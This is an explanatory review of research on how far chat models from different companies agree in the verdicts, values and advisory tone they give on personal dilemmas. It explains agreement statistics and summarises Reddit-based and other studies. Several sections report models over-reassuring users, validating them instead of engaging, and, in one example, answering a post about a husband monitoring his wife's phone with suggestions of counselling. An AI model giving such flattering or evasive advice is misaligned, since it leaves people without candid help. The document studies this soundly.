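# Why language models give consistent advice on personal dilemmas, and how the causes could be found

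## What does it mean for chat models to give consistent advice?

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that write replies to whatever a person types. Each is built on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use chat models for programming and office work, and also for advice on their own lives, such as whether to leave a partner, take a job or confront a friend. Such a question is a personal dilemma when every option has a drawback and there is no agreed correct answer. Although competing companies build these models, the advice they give is often similar. Researchers have begun to measure how similar it is and to investigate why.

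Suppose someone is offered a better job in a city five hours away. Their mother, who lives ten minutes from them, is ill and slowly getting weaker, though she says she will manage. They describe this to a chat model and ask whether to take the job. A good friend could recommend either option, "leave" or "stay". In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked three models about a similar case, in which an eldest child has a career opportunity abroad, ageing parents who need regular support, and younger siblings who cannot manage alone.

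### How often people ask, and whether they follow the answer

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that people asked questions like these in about 6% of roughly 639,000 conversations that the company sampled from its chat model, Claude, in March and April 2026. Of those requests, 26% were about careers and 12% were about relationships.

The best evidence on whether people follow the advice comes from a randomised trial run largely by the UK government's AI Security Institute. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,302 UK residents each had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people in the advice groups said they had followed the model's advice,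 against 59.5% in the control group. The figure was 64.8% among people who had talked about careers, and it stayed above 60% for high-stakes advice. Well-being was slightly lower in the advice groups than in the control group right after the conversation, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. The rates of following advice are self-reported, and the high rate in the control group suggests that some people will say they followed almost any suggestion. Even if the true rates are much lower, a model that leans towards "leave" could influence many people's decisions.

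People also seem to give a model's view about as much weight as a person's. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but that human and model advice on everyday moral dilemmas persuaded them equally. *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a handful of models now fill the role of many separate advisers, so that millions of people take on the same moral commitments without choosing them. The essay relies on an analogy with a television series and offers no measurements of advice. A narrower problem is that someone who asks Claude about the job, then asks Gemini, and hears "leave" from both will probably count two opinions. The second reply adds almost nothing if both models lean that way for reasons unconnected with this particular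 mother.

### Verdict, value, approach and wording

Two replies about the job offer can recommend the same option, put the same value first, treat the person the same way, or use the same words. They can match in any one of these ways and differ in the others.

The verdict is the option a model recommends or, in studies of quarrels, the party it blames. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, collected verdicts on 10,826 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The seven models they tested could blame the writer, the other party, both or neither, or answer that the post held too little information. A model asked about the job offer may also decline to choose. Researchers must then either count "no recommendation" as a verdict or drop the case,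 and the rate of agreement will depend on which they do.

The value is what the reply appeals to in support of its verdict. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, wrote replies to eight everyday dilemmas so that either of two values could support either of two decisions. Applied to the job offer, their scheme gives four replies:

| | Care for family | Achievement |
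|---|---|---|
| Leave | The higher salary will pay for a carer and for frequent visits. | An offer like this may not come again. |
| Stay | Being nearby is how you look after her. | A year more here will put you in line for a bigger job. |

Readers can tell an adviser's recommendation apart from the value behind it. Park and colleagues kept only dilemmas for which annotators, who did not know the intended labels, could identify both at least 85% of the time. The distinction also affects which adviser users prefer. When 121 participants chose an adviser to consult, they most often picked the one that argued from their own values but reached the opposite decision (40% of choices). They chose it more often than an adviser that shared only their decision or one that shared both.

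A study that measures values therefore cannot replace one that measures verdicts. Jeripity Venkata had two other models score each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Even a reply that advises the person to stay near their mother could well score as individualist if the reason it gives is "you would regret leaving."

The advisory approach is how a reply treats the person: whether it comforts, challenges or gives practical help. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, place replies on two scales. One runs from challenging to soothing. The other concerns whether the reply supports the person's own judgement and a realistic view of the situation, or bypasses them. Their five categories, which they call personas, are easiest to see with the verdict held at "leave":

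- A Healer comforts, and might tell the person that moving away is no failure of love.
- A Stoic challenges, and might point out that they have not yet asked their mother what she wants.
- A Technician sets out what home care costs and how long the journey takes.
- An Enabler gives comfort with nothing behind it, such as a promise that the mother will be fine.
- A Doomer challenges without offering a way forward, and predicts regret whatever happens.

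The approach deserves separate measurement because current models resemble one another more in approach than in verdict.

Wording is the most superficial of the four, though an unusual phrase shared by several models can be a clue to a common source. Sachdeva and van Nuenen compared the vocabulary of their models' explanations on a scale from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions), giving common words less weight. Pairs of models scored between 0.25 and 0.40, while models compared with Reddit users scored 0.13 to 0.15. The models therefore wrote more like each other than like the Reddit users, even where their verdicts diverged.

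### Measuring agreement

A chat model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can reply differently when asked the same question again. Self-consistency is how often one model gives the same advice when the question is repeated. Between-model agreement is how often different models give the same advice on the same dilemma. High self-consistency does not imply between-model agreement, since one model might answer "leave" every time and another "stay" every time.

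The obvious measure of either is the share of cases in which two answers match, but it can be very misleading. The computational linguist Artstein gives the example of two people marking the words that report the renaming of a gene in a scientific text. Only about 200 of the text's 19,000 words do so. If the two marked entirely different sets of 200 words, they would still agree on 98% of the text.

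Advice has the same problem whenever one verdict dominates. Suppose two models each answer "leave" in 90% of a large set of dilemmas, and suppose that their answers are independent, so that one model's answer to a given dilemma is no guide to the other's. They will both answer "leave" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both answer "stay" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With A_o for the observed agreement and A_e for the agreement expected from the two models' overall rates,

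κ = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e).

In this example, observed and chance agreement are both 0.82, so kappa is 0. If the two models had matched in 91% of cases with the same overall rates, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports that two human annotators who chose between actions in 100 everyday dilemmas matched only 65% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30, which implies a chance agreement of about 50%. The annotators matched less often than the models with a kappa of 0, but their agreement depended more on the particular dilemmas.

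Two models can give very uniform advice even when kappa is 0. The person with the job offer would hear "leave" from both models about four times in five, but the models would show no tendency to single out the same cases as exceptions. Their shared tendency to say "leave" is still real, and it needs explaining as much as agreement on the exceptions would.

Many studies use Krippendorff's alpha instead, which handles any number of raters, gaps in the data, and ordered scales as well as plain categories. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

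α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. In one of his examples two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and match on six, so D_o is 0.4. Their twenty labels contain fourteen 0s and six 1s. Two labels drawn at random from that pool differ with probability (2 × 14 × 6) / (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is then 1 − 0.4 / 0.442 = 0.095, close to no agreement at all despite the six matches.

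Kappa bases chance agreement on each rater's own answer rates, while alpha bases it on everyone's pooled answers, so the two can differ sharply. If one model answers "leave" in 90% of cases and another, again independently, does so in 10%, they match 18% of the time. That is the rate expected from their separate habits, so kappa is 0. In the pooled answers, "leave" and "stay" are equally common, so the expected disagreement is 0.5. The observed disagreement is 0.82, which makes alpha −0.64. A negative alpha between two models may therefore reflect only opposite habits. Sachdeva and van Nuenen offer this kind of explanation for the negative values of two small models in their study.

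Their larger models show that a model can be consistent with itself without agreeing with other models. Across repeated runs, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.85 with itself and Claude Haiku had 0.89, but their alpha with each other was 0.27. Both models are now several generations old.

Kumar and colleagues measure how many advisory approaches a model in effect uses across many situations. They take the share p of replies that falls under each approach, compute the entropy H = −Σ p ln p, and report its exponential, e^H. A model that used all five approaches equally would score 5, and a model that used two equally would score 2. If a model comforts in 95% of its replies and challenges in 5%, H is about 0.199 and the effective number is about 1.2. The score describes variety within a model. Two models could both score 1 while one always comforted and the other always challenged, so a comparison between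 models also has to record which approach dominates.

### How developers make a chat model

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers feed the network text from web pages, books and other sources. An algorithm adjusts the network's internal settings, called weights, so that it predicts each next piece of text better. The result is a base model, which continues text whether or not the continuation helps anyone. If someone gives it the message about the job and the mother, it may produce a sympathetic comment, a rude one, or another paragraph of the same person's story, since any of these could follow on a real web page.

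Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into a chat model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example replies written by people or other models. After SFT, the model answers a question instead of continuing the text, and it has picked up much of the examples' tone. Training on another model's replies is called distillation, and it can pass on that model's habits as well as its skills.

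Preference tuning then trains the model on judgements about replies. The model writes two answers about the job offer, for example, and a person or another model marks the better one. Training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the weights directly from such pairs, while in reinforcement learning the model keeps producing new replies and a scoring system rewards the better ones. In a recent example from Anthropic concerning relationship advice, Claude wrote two responses to each of a set of invented scenarios, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's constitution, a document that sets out how the model should behave. Kumar and colleagues point out a general limit of preference feedback: people judge advice by what it does for them over time, but developers collect ratings when people read the reply,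 before the raters can know how the advice turned out.

Most companies release only the finished chat model. Olmo 3, an openly released model family, also includes versions from successive training stages. Researchers can give the same dilemma to the base model, the SFT model and the later versions to see when a tendency appears.

Researchers can also look inside a model if they have its weights. As the model processes a message, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each piece of text. A trait or concept often corresponds to a pattern in the activations, called a direction. To find a direction for comfort, researchers might average the activations over many comforting replies, do the same for challenging replies, and subtract the second average from the first. They can then measure the trait in new activations by how strongly those line up with the direction.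 Adding the direction to the activations while the model writes, called steering, can make the reply more comforting. Researchers can also use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some piece of information from activations, such as whether a situation calls for comfort or challenge, before the model has written a word. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it to write the reply.

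### Candidate causes

Models may sometimes agree without a shared cause, because the details of a dilemma can favour one option and because strong leans will often coincide when there are only two options. Shared pretraining text may also contribute. Jeripity Venkata suggests, without testing it, that English-language self-help books, relationship forums and therapy transcripts push models towards individual choice. Preference tuning may have similar effects at every company if raters reward similar replies and the companies' written rules require similar conduct. Distillation could make one model's advice resemble another's even where the two companies' raters and rules differ. The models may also have acquired much the same assistant character, or similar internal structure, so that a general disposition to be warm and supportive shapes what they tell someone with a dilemma about a job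 and an ailing mother.

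## Do different models recommend the same choice?

How often models recommend the same choice depends mostly on the kind of dilemma. Leading models from three companies agree about nine times in ten on short moral questions that people mostly answer the same way. On quarrels that divide human readers, slightly older models from the same companies gave matching verdicts in only 53% to 66% of cases. Models look more alike in the values their choices favour, but two models can favour the same value and still give many people opposite advice.

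### Early models on Reddit quarrels

Early chat models often gave very different verdicts. In a January 2025 study, Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested seven models on "Am I the Asshole" posts from October 2022 to March 2023, late enough that the models had probably not seen them in training. Each model judged every post three times, except GPT-4, which judged them twice because of the cost.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen compared seven models' verdicts on Reddit posts, and on most posts three to five of the models agreed. They chose one post as an example partly because the verdicts varied. Its writer had refused to go into a shop and buy emergency contraception for her 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety and was too embarrassed to ask for it. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 blamed the writer. Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 sided with her, reasoning that the sister had to learn to cope with her anxiety. GPT-4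 and Mistral blamed nobody, and Gemma blamed both sisters. Reddit's top comment blamed the writer because a possible pregnancy is a bad time to teach self-reliance, a point that most of the models overlooked.

The average Krippendorff's alpha across all 21 pairs of models is about −0.13. This apparent systematic disagreement comes mostly from two small models that gave unusual verdicts, Llama 2 and Mistral. Llama 2 blamed the writer in 79.2% of posts and the other party in only 1%. Mistral blamed both sides, blamed neither or asked for more information in 86% of posts, compared with about 6% for Reddit's top comments. All eleven pairs that include either model have a negative alpha, down to −0.64 for Mistral and Claude Haiku.

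Without those two, the average over the remaining ten pairs is 0.14. Among the four commercial models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude Haiku and PaLM 2), the average is 0.25, and individual pairs range from 0.13 to 0.33. The apparent systematic disagreement therefore came from the small models, but the larger ones still agreed only weakly. Random variation between runs explains some of this weak agreement. GPT-3.5 had an alpha of only 0.60 with itself, so its verdicts changed too much between runs to reliably match another model's. Random variation explains much less of the disagreement between GPT-4 and Claude Haiku, which were both very consistent with themselves.

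Even so, people would often have received the same advice from different models. Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 blamed the other party in 87% and 88% of posts. Given those rates and an alpha of 0.33, the two must have agreed on roughly 85% of posts.

The more of the seven models blamed the writer of a Reddit post, the larger the share of commenters who did so too, and the same held for verdicts against the other party. The share of commenters rose most steeply where three to five models agreed. So even models that agreed little with one another were responding to something in the posts that human readers also noticed. Llama 2 was an exception when Sachdeva and van Nuenen looked at its repeated runs alone. It blamed the writer almost every time, so its votes were of little use for predicting what commenters thought.

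### Newer models on posts that divide readers

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), a later study by the same two researchers, compared the newer models GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1,000 posts from the same forum. These were the posts on which commenters disagreed most, out of 3,272 collected from the first three months of 2025. The models worked in pairs. Each gave its first verdict without seeing the other's, so the first round directly measures agreement between models. If the verdicts differed, the models read each other's explanations and answered again, for up to four rounds.

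In the table below, the last two columns are calculated from the verdict rates that the study reports for each model.

| Pair | Same first verdict | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.1% | 47% | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.0% | 36% | 0.27 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | 45% | 0.15 |

The newer models' kappas fall in about the same range as the alphas of the four earlier commercial models, which gives no sign that models from different companies had converged. The comparison is rough because the newer models judged only the most contested posts, and their verdicts would probably have matched more often on a typical sample.

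Much of the mismatch arose because the models assigned blame at different rates overall. GPT-4.1 blamed the other party in 79% to 85% of posts and the writer in about 4%, while Gemini blamed the writer in a third. DeepSeek-V3.2, added later, blamed the other party in 91%, which made it much closer to GPT-4.1 than to Gemini. Gemini was also unusually sensitive to its instructions. When it judged the same posts with no mention of a debate, it blamed the other party in about 27% of them instead of 51%. Its verdicts under the two sets of instructions matched only about 54% of the time, hardly more often than they matched the verdicts of other companies' models.

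After reading each other's explanations, the models usually agreed on a verdict, leaving only 9% to 17% of posts unresolved after four rounds. GPT-4.1 almost never changed its first verdict, doing so in 3.1% of posts against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini, while Claude changed its verdict in 28% and Gemini in 41%. The pattern changed when the models answered in turn. GPT-4.1 immediately agreed with Claude on nearly 90% of posts when Claude went first, but Claude immediately agreed on only about 40% when GPT-4.1 went first, fewer than when the two answered separately.

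When someone pastes one model's advice into another and asks for a second opinion, seeing that advice may make the second model more likely to agree or more likely to disagree. Two matching replies are therefore better evidence if neither model has seen the other's.

### Easier questions and famous ones

Agreement is much higher when the questions are easier. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 on 500 items from ETHICS, a collection of short moral questions with fixed answer options. Pairs of models gave the same answer to 91.2% of the items on average, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.815. The human annotators agreed with one another slightly less, with 88.1% agreement and a kappa of 0.755.

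Few of these items resemble a personal dilemma. In one, a person who is supposed to walk the dog soon says, "No because I walked him yesterday." All the annotators judged this an unreasonable excuse. The decision about the job and the ailing mother has no such obvious answer. The 91% figure is therefore probably a ceiling for agreement on personal dilemmas rather than an estimate of it.

The models also agreed with each other on an item where they disagreed with people. In it, a man who has sold a customer a nice truck says he deserves to have that customer advertise him well. All the human annotators found this reasonable, but Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all found it unreasonable, apparently because nobody had promised the seller anything. The item shows that models from three companies can depart from human opinion in the same direction, but not how often this happens, because Machidon and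 colleagues picked it as an illustration.

A similar contrast between easy and hard cases appears with dilemmas from moral philosophy and psychology. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) questioned eight models from eight companies, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. All eight said that a husband may steal a drug to save his dying wife if he cannot afford it. Seven would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, and the eighth, Mistral's model, declined to choose. Six would not push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, Gemini would, and Mistral's model again declined to choose.

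The models disagreed about which of nine people to leave out of a lifeboat with room for eight. Four left out an artist, three a grandmother, and Claude an able-bodied sailor. All 28 pairs of models agreed about the stolen drug, but only 9 pairs agreed about the lifeboat. Neuman and colleagues point out that the story of the stolen drug strongly encourages readers to side with the husband, because the price is extortionate, the drug is certain to work, and he has tried everything else. The models also recognised most of these dilemmas and could recite the standard arguments about them. They are much less likely to have encountered the exact circumstances of someone asking about their own mother.

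All the verdict figures so far come from models that their makers have since replaced. Most also come from tasks in which the model picks from a short list of answers, while a person asking for advice usually receives several paragraphs.

### A shared ranking of values

Some of the clearest similarities between models concern values. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used 5,728 dilemmas posted in four Reddit forums for advice on careers, on friendship, from men and from women. Each dilemma had two options. In one dilemma, the writer could move to a city or stay in a small town, which is similar to the choice between the job and the mother.

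The researchers had GPT-4o name the main value behind each option in one to four words. Two of the researchers checked 800 of these labels and accepted 92%. Repeated clustering then reduced 2,288 distinct labels to four broad values: Exploration & Growth, Security & Stability, Achievement & Impact, and Benevolence & Connection. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then each chose one option in every dilemma, without giving reasons. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, about 92.5% of the choices stayed the same.

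Chen and colleagues summarise the choices with a winning rate. For two values i and j,

R_ij = (number of times the model chooses the option for i) / (number of dilemmas that set i against j).

The overall winning rate of a value is the average of its rates against the other three:

R_i = (R_ij + R_ik + R_il) / 3.

Suppose a model chooses growth in 60 of 100 dilemmas that set growth against connection, a rate of 0.60. If its rate for growth is 0.55 against security and 0.50 against achievement, its overall rate for growth is the average, 0.55. An overall rate above 0.5 means the model chooses that value more often than not.

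In all three models, Benevolence & Connection had the lowest overall winning rate, and the gap between it and each of the other values was statistically significant. Growth also beat security in all three, but its lead over achievement was not statistically significant in any of them, so the evidence that connection comes last is stronger than the evidence that growth comes first. Growth had a higher winning rate than connection in each of the four forums, though for DeepSeek the difference in the men's forum could have been due to chance. All three models also favoured security more, and growth less, in the women's forum than in the careers forum.

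We can't tell from the winning rates whether all three models would tell the person with the job offer to leave. Two models could each choose growth over connection in 60 of the same 100 dilemmas and agree on as few as 20 or as many as 100. They would agree on all 100 if they chose growth in the same 60. If their growth choices overlapped in only 20, each would choose growth in 40 dilemmas where the other chose connection, so they would agree on just those 20. If their choices were independent, they would agree on about 52, since 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

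If two models both choose a value at a rate p above one half, they must agree on at least a share 2p − 1 of the dilemmas. At a rate of 0.95, the minimum agreement is 90%, but at 0.60 it is only 20%. Averaging over the three opposing values loses more information, because two models can choose growth at the same overall rate while one mostly sacrifices security for it and the other mostly sacrifices connection. Chen and colleagues have published the models' individual choices along with the dilemmas, so other researchers can calculate the agreement directly.

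Models can rank values almost identically and still make different choices. Neuman and colleagues asked eight models to rank five moral concerns. Seven put care first and fairness second, Gemini reversed those two, and all eight put purity last. Yet between them, the models chose three different people to leave out of the lifeboat. A ranking of values does not determine whether caring about people means keeping the sailor who can row or protecting the grandmother.

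The winning rate also may not reflect the models' own reasons. The models in Chen and colleagues' study returned only an option, and GPT-4o judged which value each option represented. If a model recommended taking the job because the salary would pay for the mother's care, the choice could still count as a win for growth. The study has no human choices for comparison. Security against connection was the most common conflict in the friendship forum, and some of those writers may well have been asking whether to keep a friend who treated them badly. Sensible human advisers might often choose against connection across the forum's dilemmas too.

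### Do the models give the same reasons?

Machidon and colleagues did ask for reasons. When annotators or models judged an everyday action to be wrong, they also selected one or more principles from a list of ten, such as harm, honesty, keeping promises and respect. To measure the overlap between two selections, the researchers divided the number of principles in both by the number in at least one. If one rater selects harm and respect and another selects harm and honesty, the overlap is one third.

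Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had an overlap of 0.69 in the reasons they gave, while human annotators had an average overlap of 0.42 with one another. The overlap between people and models was 0.35. The "agreement without alignment" in the paper's title therefore refers to people and models, who often reach the same verdict for different reasons.

People and models tended to give different reasons for rejecting an excuse. In one item, someone is asked whether they are supposed to pay cash at a toll booth and replies, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across all the items about excuses, the three leading models chose "morally wrong" in 57% of their answers, whereas people most often chose "irrelevant", in 38%. People also referred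 to promises more often than to any other principle in these items, while the models mentioned promises much less often.

The results have some limits. The five annotators had broadly Central European backgrounds, and a more varied group might have agreed less with one another. Choosing reasons from a fixed list also makes overlap more likely than writing them freely would. Finally, the reasons a model gives after a verdict are not reliable evidence of how it reached that verdict.

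On contested dilemmas, the reasons models give vary more from company to company. In the debate study, Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identify up to five values in each explanation from a list of 48. GPT-4.1's explanations cited personal autonomy, consent and honest communication more often than its partners' did. Claude's more often cited constructive dialogue and reconciliation, and Gemini's more often cited empathy. When two models agreed on a verdict, their explanations shared roughly three values out of five, an overlap of about 0.4 to 0.5. The overlap was lower when they disagreed.

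An overlap of 0.5 indicates more agreement than it seems to. When Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the same explanations twice, its two lists overlapped by only 0.64, so even two models with identical reasons would have scored well below 1.

### Advice in ordinary prose

A reply to a personal dilemma usually contains several suggestions, such as talking to the mother, asking the employer for a later start date, and working out what home care would cost. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to compare such replies. It uses 3,023 dilemmas from a Danish radio programme on which three guests advise listeners. In one, a woman learns that her partner still goes for walks with his former girlfriend and mentions it only when asked. On average, the guests proposed nearly seven courses of action per dilemma and advised against one or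 two more.

The researchers gave several models the dilemma alone, as an ordinary user would, and let them answer freely. A language model then extracted the separate suggestions from each reply, and another judged which ones matched the guests' suggestions. The score averages two measures. The first counts the matches on which the model and the guests took the same side, then divides by the total number of suggestions from both. The second is the share of matched suggestions on which they took the same side. Gemma 3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.516 and 0.522, with no statistically reliable difference between them. The best model scored 0.568 and the worst scored 0.484.

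These scores are not percentages of agreement, since two identical lists of five suggestions would score 5/10 on the first measure and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.75. GPT-5 and Gemini could also have similar scores but give different advice, if each matched the guests on different suggestions. But the method works for any two replies, so comparing models' replies directly would measure how much the models agree when they give advice in the form people actually receive it.

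Financial advice is easier to compare because it can be expressed in dollars. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances and write requests for advice on spending and investing. They sent these requests to GPT-5.2, adjusting the figures to fit simulated people of different ages and incomes. A second model converted each reply into dollar amounts for spending and for four kinds of investment. The researchers then simulated the outcomes for people who followed the advice every year from age 22.

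GPT-5.2 recommended putting about 65% of savings into shares on average, with the proportion falling after about age 45. It mentioned readily accessible savings, such as an emergency fund, in 84% of its replies, although only 6% of the respondents had raised the subject. The researchers repeated the simulation with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Terra and found similar patterns of spending and investment over a lifetime.

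They also calculated how patient and how cautious a person would have to be to choose what each model recommended. Patience is expressed as a discount factor, the weight a person gives to next year's spending relative to this year's, which is normally a little below 1. The advice implied a factor of 1.034 for GPT-5.2, 1.032 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 1.054 for Gemini. All three factors are above 1, so the advice suits someone who cares more about next year's spending than this year's. The implied aversion to risk was also nearly the same, at 5.3, 5.3 and 5.1.

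This striking similarity is between averages over many simulated lives, so the models could still have given quite different advice to the same person in the same year. Two of the three models also come from OpenAI, so the comparison covers only two companies. And personal finance has well-known rules of thumb that any adviser might repeat. More than 98% of the withdrawals that GPT-5.2 recommended in retirement were at or below 4% of savings, in line with a rule that human financial advisers have used for decades, but there is no comparable rule for how far from an ailing mother someone may live.

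## Do different models treat the person asking in the same way?

Chat models from different companies are more alike in how they treat the person asking than in the verdicts they give. They reassure people more than Reddit commenters do and recommend drastic action less often. The size of this difference depends heavily on how researchers score the replies, and some models are much blunter than others. Models that treat people similarly can still give very different verdicts, partly because a model that reassures whoever is asking can side with either person in the same quarrel.

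### Scoring an advisory approach

To sort replies into the five approaches, Kumar and colleagues have a language model read each post and reply and score the reply on their two scales. The first score is −1 if the reply is hard to hear, 0 if it is neutral and +1 if it soothes. The second runs from −2 to +2. It is positive if the reply connects its advice to the person's own circumstances, values and choices, and 0 if the reply offers only practical help. It is negative if the reply bypasses the person's judgement, for instance by agreeing blindly, giving orders without explanation or claiming to know what someone else is thinking. The two scores together determine the approach:

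| Second score | Challenging (−1) | Neutral (0) | Soothing (+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or +2 | Stoic | Healer | Healer |
| 0 | Doomer | Technician | Enabler |
| −1 or −2 | Doomer | Enabler | Enabler |

The names describe the replies only roughly. A matter-of-fact reply that helps the person with the job offer work out what they would regret most counts as a Healer reply, although it offers no comfort. A reply that gives only a kind sentence and then the price of home care counts as an Enabler reply, although it does no harm.

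### Leading models and Reddit commenters

Kumar and colleagues took posts from 13 Reddit forums, on subjects such as personal finance, weight loss, depression and infidelity. They paired each post with its top-rated comment and gave the post to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro without naming the forum. The comparison covers 1,280 posts. The main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, classed 91.3% to 99.8% of each model's replies as Healer, compared with 46.2% of the human comments. The effective number of approaches, out of 5, was 1.01 for GPT-5.1, 1.24 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini, compared with 3.87 for the commenters.

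Two other models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, scored the same replies and found a smaller share of Healer replies everywhere:

| Share of Healer replies | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit commenters | 46.2% | 13.8% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.8% | 78.8% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% | 63.4% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.3% | 55.4% | 65.4% |

With GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, Claude and Gemini both gave a Healer reply to at least 86.8% of posts (95.5 + 91.3 − 100). With Gemma as the judge, that minimum falls to 18.8%. The true overlap could be much higher, but how nearly uniform the headline figures look depends on which model judges the replies.

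The second scale is harder to apply. When one of the researchers labelled 427 replies by hand, GPT-5.4-nano matched the researcher's score 73% of the time on the first scale but only 47% of the time on the second. This matters because the second scale separates constructive challenge from mere harshness, and helpful comfort from unhelpful comfort.

All three judges' classifications showed the models using Healer more than people did and varying their approach less. The classifications differed on whether models avoid constructive challenge. GPT-5.4-nano classed 4.1% of Gemini's replies as Stoic, compared with 7.6% of the human ones. Gemma classed a higher share of Gemini's replies than of human replies as Stoic (26.7% against 21.7%), and so did Qwen, by a wider margin (20.5% against 8.5%).

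Doomer replies made up at most 3% of any model's replies under every judge, but 16% to 32% of the human ones. Doomer and Enabler together made up 41% to 65% of the top-rated human comments, depending on the judge. Much of the variety in human advice therefore came from the two approaches that Kumar and colleagues regard as failures.

The commenters also changed their approach more than the models did from one kind of problem to another. GPT-5.4-nano scored 26% of their replies about domestic violence as something other than Healer, compared with 93% of their replies when Reddit had blamed the writer for a quarrel. Gemini also departed from Healer most often in those quarrels, but only in 26% of them. GPT-5.1 did so in at most 1.1% of posts on any subject.

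Many commenters wrote the 1,280 human replies, so the figure of 3.87 is a poor guide to how flexible any one human adviser is. A single person who answered every post might be as consistent in approach as a model. The figure is more relevant to someone who wants several opinions. Different commenters are likely to approach the job offer differently, whereas three models will probably all start from the person's feelings and priorities.

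### Advice about leaving a partner

The shared manner can be seen in relationship advice, where the options include leaving someone. *Recognition Without Authorization* (Van Nuenen, 2026) compared responses from four small, cheap models with top-voted comments on 11,565 posts from Reddit's relationship advice forum. The models were GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Ministral 8B and a version of DeepSeek V3. Each received only the text of the post, with no instruction to give advice.

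The study relies on counts of words and phrases. Its leave ratio is

leave ratio = leave words / (leave words + stay words),

where the leave words include "break up" and "divorce", and the stay words include "forgive" and "communicate". A second measure compares phrases that permit action, such as "you can leave", with phrases that validate the person, such as "you deserve better" or "that sounds really hard".

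| | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, 153 clearest posts | Action phrases per validating phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit's top comments | 0.58 | 0.87 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.4 |
| Gemini | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.2 |
| Ministral | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.2 |

Commenters used about five phrases that permitted action for every one that validated the person. The models used roughly four validating phrases for every one that permitted action, mostly because they expressed sympathy more than 100 times as often as commenters did. One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top commenter called this controlling and told her to start planning her exit. GPT-4.1-nano wrote that her frustration was understandable, then suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

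The models used terms such as "gaslighting" and "red flag" about as often as the commenters did. Van Nuenen concludes that the models recognise harm but hold back from telling people to act on it. GPT-4.1-nano urged people to consider their partner's point of view about 10 times as often as the commenters did, and Ministral about 32 times as often. Their tone was thus sympathetic to the person asking, but they did not always take that person's side.

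The 153 clearest posts are those in which at least 70% of the substantial, upvoted comments used leave words. Many describe controlling behaviour or infidelity. The gap between commenters and models was wider on these posts, and Van Nuenen argues that the models limit how directive their advice gets, however clear the situation is. The figures support a weaker claim, because the models' language shifted about as much in proportion as the commenters' did, from a lower starting point. The models' leave ratios were 40% to 70% higher on these posts than on the whole set, and the top comments' ratio was 50% higher. Choosing posts by the leave words in their comments also made a high human ratio almost certain.

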